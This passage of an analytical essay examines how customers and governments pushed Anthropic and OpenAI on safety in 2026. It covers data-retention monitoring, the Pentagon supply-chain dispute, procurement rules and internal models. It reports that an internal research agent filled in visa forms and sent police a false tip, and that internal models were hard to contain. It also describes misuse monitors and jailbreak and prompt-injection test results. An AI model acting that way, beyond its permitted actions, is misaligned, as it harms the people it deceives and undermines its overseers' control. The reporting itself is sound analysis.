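In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic again called the retention rule essential. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised customers that they could keep zero retention, and said that some recent models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with many organisations' obligations. Its rival offer was mostly a promise at first, since only early customers were testing the system. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

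The next day, news leaked that Anthropic would let businesses keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic had been preparing the change for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce, according to a report on a Chinese financial news site, 中财网's *Anthropic修改AI数据保留政策 企业获自主控制权* (2026). Customers had therefore persuaded Anthropic to make the change before OpenAI made its announcement.

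OpenAI may still have affected the terms. On 26 August, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the leaked plan still required companies to keep 30 days of logs and did not restore zero retention. On 1 September, Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. Without this temporary exemption, customers would have had months to try OpenAI instead. It is therefore the concession most likely to have been a response to OpenAI, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

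Journalists mostly credited the customers for the change. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes it to pushback from businesses and also notes OpenAI's offer. The word "Drops" in the title overstates the change, because Anthropic's published policy still requires 30-day retention for organisations with zero-retention agreements unless the company has notified them of their eligibility.

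### How the two systems work

A company using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can store its prompts and Claude's replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs that an employee's login has been stolen. They also look for agents exceeding their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

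When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report contains no prompts or replies, so the customer can feed it into its ordinary security software without spreading confidential text. The customer's staff then look up the conversations and decide whether the alarm was real. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), they report back to Anthropic. Anthropic's employees cannot read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, Amazon and Google run the detection themselves.

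Anthropic does not charge for the system, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Customers can also choose to use only some of the controls, such as holding the encryption keys.

OpenAI's design is similar but gives the developer a more definite role after an alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share conversations with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes flags going directly to the customer and mentions no separate signal to Anthropic.

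| Arrangement | Where prompts and replies are kept | Checks across conversations | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Nowhere, with exceptions for law and misuse | No | Normally nobody at the developer |
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or its cloud partner, for 30 days | Yes | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | Yes | The customer's staff |
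| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

Anthropic says its system offers the privacy of zero retention, although a copy of the data still exists. A company's own copy could be stolen, or a court could order the company to produce it. This problem is familiar to a bank that already stores millions of sensitive records, but it may matter more to a small law firm that wanted no record at all.

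Anthropic had aimed to make the system broadly available by late autumn, but on 23 November it opened only a public beta for eligible customers. Microsoft's cloud was not yet included. Companies have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access.

### Did customers weaken the safeguard or improve it?

Business customers' rejection of the safety measure weakened it during the autumn. When Anthropic announced the temporary exemption, it wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not sufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. Yet it used roughly that arrangement again for eligible customers from 1 September until at least 23 November, almost twelve weeks. The exemption covered the model that in June Anthropic had considered too capable to offer without logs. Anthropic chose which customers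 were eligible, and a large bank is much less likely than an anonymous start-up to be a front for criminals, but criminals can steal a bank's login details too.

The permanent system is harder to judge. It restores the analysis across conversations, but the developer's reviewers no longer read what it flags. Those reviewers could recognise a technique they had seen at another company, and they had no reason to protect the customer. A bank will want to stop a thief who is using its AI account, but if a senior employee is using the account to spy on a competitor, the bank may prefer to deal with the matter quietly or not at all. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline or penalty for a customer that ignores a flag. Keeping each company's logs separate may also make it harder to spot an attacker who spreads the work over stolen accounts at several companies.

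The customer's staff have their own advantages. They know whether the person asking about remote access works in the security department, and they can phone to check. In some industries, they can also read documents that Anthropic's reviewers could not lawfully see.

The best argument for the new system is that more companies will accept it. Under the June rule, a company that refused retention could not use Fable 5 at all, so refusals created no unmonitored traffic on that model. But the company's employees would probably have used another powerful model, perhaps one with weaker monitoring. Whether the public gained from the new system depends on what those companies would have done without it.

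In an invented example, criminals make 100 attempts to misuse powerful models through the accounts of companies that want zero retention. Checking each request separately stops 30% of attempts, while analysing the stored logs correctly flags 80%. Under the June rule, Anthropic acts on every correct flag, but only 30% of the companies accept the rule, and the rest use a competitor that checks each request separately. Under the new system, 90% of the companies accept monitoring, but the companies' staff act on only some of the flags.

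| Arrangement | Attempts stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| June rule | 45 |
| Temporary zero retention for everybody | 30 |
| New system, customers act on three-quarters of flags | 57 |
| New system, customers act on half of flags | 39 |

With these numbers, the new system does better than the June rule if customers act on more than about 58% of correct flags. The old system would have been better if nearly every company had eventually accepted the June rule. It would also look better if the companies that refused had gone back to older, less capable models, because misuse of those models does less damage.

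Detection figures could settle much of this, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's gives any. A fairer test than counting the attacks each system catches would be to plant the same simulated attacks in customers' traffic under each arrangement, including some spread over several accounts, and compare how many the system flags and how many somebody stops. Planted attacks are needed because nobody can count the real ones a system misses. An outside organisation could run the test at a few volunteer companies without seeing their real conversations. Anthropic would also need to publish how often customers dismiss flags that its own reviewers would have confirmed, how long customers take to respond, and how much traffic comes from companies that had refused the June rule.

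The new system is probably at least as good as the June rule for large, closely regulated companies, because stolen logins and runaway agents threaten those companies as well as outsiders. This is less likely to be true for companies that would lose little from an attack on somebody else.

### Why Anthropic gave way

Customers were almost certain to notice the retention rule, because they had to change a setting before they could use the model. They would be less likely to notice a developer shortening its safety testing from six weeks to one, because that change requires nothing of them.

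Once customers knew about the rule, they had strong reasons to object. A bank's security chief who approved it might have broken a promise to clients or a regulator's instructions. Buyers could refuse without having any view about AI safety, and their lawyers and security staff already had the authority to block purchases.

Many customers could also use OpenAI's models without much trouble, and after 19 August they could name a specific alternative in negotiations. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours discussing the problem with customers, according to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of a CNBC report. In Hirschman's terms, the customers relied mainly on voice and could still exit if the talks failed.

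Customers also acted together. Anthropic consulted groups including the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight of the center's members worked with Anthropic to define what a major bank would need, including who holds the data and the keys, and when a human may look at the data. Anthropic says its wider discussions included a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. Companies such as Visa, Mastercard and Comcast checked that the design would suit other industries.

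Acting jointly made the banks' request cheaper to grant, because Anthropic could build one design for all of them instead of building and maintaining dozens. It also meant that no bank had to work out the design alone. Unlike most groups of customers, the banks had an organisation in which their security chiefs already discussed shared risks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, as saying the result was "exactly what we asked for". The quotation comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, for which a company would naturally choose its most satisfied customers.

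Anthropic could satisfy these customers without giving up monitoring altogether, which probably made the decision easier. Many of them wanted help watching their own AI agents, and the new system provides it. They objected mainly to a supplier holding the logs and its employees reading them. If they had objected to the automated analysis itself, Anthropic would have had to choose between losing them and abandoning a safeguard it had called essential.

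## What happens when the customer is a government?

The banks that objected to Anthropic's retention rule could do little more than threaten to buy elsewhere. A government can also regulate a supplier, bar its own contractors from using the supplier's products, or in some circumstances force the supplier to sell. In June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which no private customer could have done.

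Governments also write more of their own terms. Most businesses accept a developer's usage restrictions, the clauses that forbid certain uses of its models, because they have no interest in the forbidden uses, such as building weapons. An army or an intelligence agency may want to use the models in those ways.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public history of what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic allowed military users to do many things it forbade other customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's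 approval.

Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping a use that these restrictions forbade. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

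Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it, as an essential supplier, to provide Claude without restrictions.

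Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement threatened far more than the Pentagon's own purchases. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the military, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. Taken literally, the order would have cut off those sales and much of the computing power that Claude runs on.

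The formal designation that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded the company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memorandum that described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

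### What OpenAI agreed to instead

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes" but included terms meant to prevent the uses that worried Anthropic. The contract limited the military to cloud access, left OpenAI in control of its technical safeguards, and cited existing surveillance laws and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It barred the models from independently directing such weapons where law or department policy required human control.

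That clause forbids less than Anthropic's restriction did. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main limit on them is a Pentagon directive that the defense secretary can rewrite. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

After protests from staff and customers, OpenAI got the Pentagon to add a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. Only days earlier, the department had punished Anthropic for insisting on a similar limit. This suggests that the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about surveillance itself, and perhaps also about Anthropic having argued its case in public.

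### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose the government, Congress passes the laws, and commanders follow them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. The maker of a fighter jet does not approve its missions. If every AI company added its own exceptions, an officer would have to keep track of several companies' rules as well as the law.

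The department also feared that restrictions would interfere with combat. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer under attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

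Anthropic presented its restrictions partly as a judgment about its own product. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that they came from knowing how the models behave and fail. The company considered Claude too unreliable to choose whom to kill. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated AI. Agencies can lawfully buy people's location records from data brokers, but until recently they could not examine everyone's because they had too few analysts.

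Anthropic also denied that it wanted a veto over military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Google had set a precedent for withdrawing in 2018, when thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company chose not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that tries to direct operations, but weak against one that declines to sell. Anthropic was between the two, because it wanted to keep selling, but on two conditions. Its technology was already in classified systems, and the Pentagon expected removing it to take months, which gave Anthropic more influence than a company bidding for new work. But the Pentagon had accepted those conditions for years before it demanded their removal.

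It is also uncertain how much the restrictions protected anyone. The Pentagon said it had no interest in the forbidden uses. If so, it would have given up little by agreeing to the restrictions. Anthropic could not have detected a violation itself and would have depended on the department's lawyers or a whistleblower. The clauses would have mattered most if a future administration wanted to pursue one of the forbidden uses and its own lawyers objected that the contract prohibited it.

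### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts:

| | Law on military supply chains (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
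| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The Pentagon may still choose another supplier lawfully | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin examined the Pentagon's technical case and found very little evidence for it. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

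Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. In her view, the government's conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage, since it had kept negotiating with Anthropic and later worked with the company on Mythos, a model with advanced cyber skills. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

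The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges had already been cautious in April, when they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

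Differences in wording between the two laws explain part of the disagreement. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin did not think a domestic company that disagreed with the government fitted that description. The 2018 law refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier, though the third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the definition. The wording can't explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about retaliation, since they were judging the same events.

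The best evidence supporting the Pentagon's fear of constrained models comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because its safeguards could not distinguish a government scientist from a terrorist. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the military used a different version whose monitoring could not block anything. But a company could in principle train a future model to refuse certain military tasks without telling the buyer. The Pentagon would have to find this out through its own tests, as it would with any other developer's model.

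For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had almost finished transferring its classified work. Contractors are freer to use Claude than Hegseth first announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the San Francisco court that the directives did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers.

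Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request in a legal brief, warning that the ruling threatens every defence contractor, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

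### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The lost contract itself was small. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $200 million in less than two days.

The wider ban could have cost Anthropic far more. The company told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss, for example, would equal about 9% of the roughly $33 billion the company took in during the first nine months of the year. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

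The actual loss was probably well below that forecast, which assumed all the measures would stay in place. Lin blocked them after four weeks, before most contractors had decided what to do. According to Defense News, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, but it has published no breakdown separating cancelled contracts from sales it had only expected to make. Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, so it could sell other customers some of the capacity the government gave up.

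Anthropic's gains are even harder to measure. Consumers rushed to Claude after the dispute, while the company's share of business customers kept growing at about the same rate as before. To replace $100 million a year, half the value of the Pentagon agreement, Anthropic would have needed about 420,000 new subscribers at $20 a month. It may well have gained that many that spring, though only some would have come because of the dispute. Its stand probably also improved its standing with researchers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

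Investors still have reason to worry about government hostility. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and damage to the company's reputation among the possible effects of such hostility.

Anthropic's survival doesn't show that other developers can safely follow its example. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size thinks there is a 1% chance that refusing a military contract will cost it half its revenue for a year, because its cloud partners would have to drop it. Its expected loss is 0.5% of annual revenue, more than twice the Pentagon agreement's annual value. A company that was growing more slowly, or that had no court order in its favour, would have even more reason to give in.

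The dispute is the clearest case so far of a customer using its power against a safety practice. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions, cared about them, could buy from other developers, and told Anthropic why it was leaving. Every condition for effective market pressure was met, but the pressure was for fewer restrictions. Anthropic kept both restrictions anyway. The pressure may have had more effect on its competitors. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several other companies, including Google and Nvidia, to use their technology on classified networks for lawful operations.

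### Can governments buy safer AI?

A government could use the same power to demand more safety. It has more reason to do so than a private buyer, because many of the third parties a dangerous model might hurt are its own citizens. Governments have done this in other industries. In the mid-1980s, when few American cars had air bags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Fords with them, which guaranteed the company an initial market for the safety feature.

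Federal rules for buying AI make only limited use of this power. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda for civilian agencies. The first requires agencies to test AI systems before putting them to "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit. Agencies must also assess the system's likely effects, monitor it, keep people in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. The second, on contracts, bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission and directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on a single supplier.

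Most of these duties fall on the agency, which may need documents and test access from the developer to meet them. The memoranda also exempt national security systems, so the federal government's main safeguards for buying AI don't apply to the kind of military work that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about.

A third OMB memorandum, from December 2025, applies to large language models. It implements an order by President Trump against what he called "woke AI", and requires suppliers to make their models truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask for documents such as the developer's usage policy and a model or system card. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier may have to pay for the system's removal. Large customers rarely attach a financial penalty to how a model behaves, and this one targets political bias rather than dangerous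 capabilities.

Civilian agencies may also follow the Pentagon's example on usage restrictions. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause giving agencies the right to use AI for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also have prevented AI systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' discretionary policies. A safeguard against helping with cyberattacks could count as such a policy unless the contract made an exception.

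California's approach gives suppliers more room to compete on safety. Since 2024 the state has asked bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell and describe it on a standard form, and the buying agency must assess the risk before signing. On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend certifications in which suppliers would explain how they prevent illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. He also told the state to review federal supply-chain designations for itself, so that a company excluded by the federal government would not automatically lose its sales to California.

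The European Union's model clauses have the most demanding terms, but each public body decides whether to use them. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the contract, document its data and design, keep logs, make human oversight possible and let the buyer audit its compliance. These clauses protect people outside the contract, such as a family whose benefits an algorithm might wrongly stop.

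| Rules | What they ask of the supplier | Developer known to have refused or lost a contract over them |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause (January 2026) | Remove restrictions on lawful uses | Anthropic |
| OMB's April 2025 memoranda | Protect government data, support the agency's testing and monitoring | None |
| OMB's neutrality memorandum (December 2025) | Supply documents, keep the model truthful and neutral | None |
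| California's purchasing rules | Disclose generative AI and describe its risks | None |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Manage risks, keep records, accept audits | None |

The lack of known refusals may mean the other rules are easy to satisfy, or that companies' decisions not to bid rarely become public. Developers can avoid the European clauses in particular, because a city, like an airline, often buys a finished product from a software vendor, and only the vendor signs the clauses.

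None of these rules would clearly stop a developer from cutting its testing for dangerous capabilities from six weeks to one. They cover the system an agency buys and how the agency uses it, so they barely apply to what a developer does with an unreleased model. A government that wanted to go further could refuse to buy from any developer that had not let an independent body test its strongest models. The sales at stake would be small for the largest developers, but being on an approved list might matter to their other customers, as it did when contractors began to reconsider using Anthropic's Claude.

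Governments have sometimes reacted to a developer's conduct without a specific rule requiring it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. *Wired* later reported that after the posts, the General Services Administration (GSA) dropped xAI from a planned deal to offer its models to federal agencies. But the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts, and the GSA signed an agreement with the company in September.

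## Which safety choices does no customer punish?

Businesses and governments mostly examine the model they are about to buy, but some of a developer's most important safety choices concern models that nobody buys. Other safety choices go unpunished because losing a buyer costs the developer very little.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers use their strongest models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic had no plans to release and that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. In August, Anthropic's staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

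Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that by November both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Many employees doubted that the companies could release such models safely, and some thought they should stop training new ones.

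A customer can't cancel a model that the developer uses only internally. It could stop buying the developer's other models in protest, but only if it learned that something had gone wrong, which sometimes even the developer doesn't know. In October Anthropic revealed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, neither attempt had any effect, because the agent left parts of the forms blank and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the authorities months afterwards, apparently because it found the incidents only when it searched its old logs. The White House responded by ordering the leading developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Customers showed no sign of minding, and Anthropic's share of firms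 on Ramp rose by one percentage point that month.

Mills reports that people at both companies have debated keeping all future frontier models internal. This would keep the models away from criminals but also end whatever influence buyers have over the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The company still has strong commercial reasons to rely on such models. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The prospectus also warns investors that misaligned models could undermine the company's safety research or introduce flaws into their successors' training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might eventually receive a product with such a flaw, but they would have little chance of tracing it to a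 model they had never seen.

The remaining checks on internal models come from the law and from the developers themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal models in their safety frameworks. Anthropic voluntarily publishes Risk Reports, but these cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model adds significant risk beyond that of its public models. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security, which no customer was in a position to request.

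### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. In the earlier worked example, safety work paid for itself only when the price was far enough above cost. A developer earns no profit on a free download, so it would lose none even if every user left after learning that it had skipped safety work. Some of these developers also sell hosted versions or cloud services, so they could lose some profit, but far less than if every user paid.

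Open-weight models have done badly in safety evaluations. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Those models are now old, and an American agency has some interest in finding fault with Chinese ones. But DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all publish open-weight models, also ranked near the bottom of the latest *AI Safety Index*, from 2026.

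These models have spread despite their poor results. The center found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Ramp uses American businesses' payments to routing services as a rough proxy for their use of open-weight and Chinese models. The share of AI-buying firms that paid for such a service rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June. The median firm in this group spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI buyer, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the choice. The proxy misses firms that run downloaded models on their own machines.

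For some buyers, a downloaded model is the safer choice. A bank that runs one on its own computers sends no prompts to anyone, which gives it more privacy than any zero-retention agreement, but a criminal who does the same gets the same privacy. Because the developer does not control the copies, it cannot watch for misuse, suspend an account or recall a faulty version as OpenAI recalled its flattering GPT-4o update.

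OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that defenders of open models consider broad access essential to competition and scientific progress. The warnings could still be right, but because they serve the companies' interests, evaluations by bodies with nothing to sell deserve more weight.

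### When another customer is waiting

A developer that lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants its product can lose customers without losing sales. Suppose it can serve 80 customers and 100 want to buy. If ten leave over a safety failure, 90 still want the 80 places, so revenue stays the same. Sales would fall only if more than 20 left. The developer would lose sales later, once it had enough computing power to serve all 100, but a company in a hurry may not give much weight to that.

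Anthropic was in roughly this position in the spring of 2026, when it was turning customers away for lack of computing power. In its October prospectus, the company still warned that without enough computing power it might be unable to "adequately serve our customers" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

The limit probably matters less now, at least for OpenAI. Its revenue reportedly stalled in the autumn, while the average price its customers on Ramp paid per token fell sharply. A company with more demand than it can meet has little reason to cut prices, although the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Anthropic's position is less clear, because its growth has slowed but Mowshowitz expects it to need even more computing power than it has ordered.

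Those orders could eventually reverse the effect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. With such large fixed costs, losing a customer will hurt Anthropic more, so customers could have more power over it in a year or two than they had last spring. However, Anthropic could use idle machines for its own research, which would bring in no revenue at first but might help it build its next model sooner.

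### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, was the earliest of the safety frameworks that large developers now have. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, set out the main changes:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
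|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk above an acceptable level | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | No promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No such duty at this level |
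| Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own if a rival's were weaker | It will also try to match better ones at similar cost |
| Reporting | No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

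Williams and Freund add a subtler reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could have forced Anthropic into expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Their view of the change was rather negative at first but became more positive, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new version also kept every safeguard already in place. But they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admitted to a high risk in a report and defended going ahead, it would probably attract much less attention than the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have caused.

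The criticism came mostly from people who study AI policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. There are no public reports of a business cancelling its contract over the change, and Anthropic had its record month on Ramp in March. Some consumers switched to Claude days after the company withdrew its best-known safety promise, because they admired the company's stand against the Pentagon.

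Customers might have reacted more if the Pentagon dispute hadn't taken up most of the attention that week, but they had little reason to. Nothing about the product changed on 24 February, and a pause would have delayed models that customers wanted. Keeping up with the policy is also hard work. Anthropic revised it again on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, so a careful buyer would have had to read four versions in about three months.

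The new policy had its first serious test in August, after the summer's break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. The old policy might have led to the same decision, since Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

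### Can developers agree to slow down together?

Developers who are each afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus treats slower development as something the whole industry would have to do. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, even with good motives.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. These customers were objecting that developers might be too cautious. The suit may be hard to win, because companies can lawfully hold the same opinion and act on it separately. But even a weak lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown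 with rivals.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked competition experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law allows.

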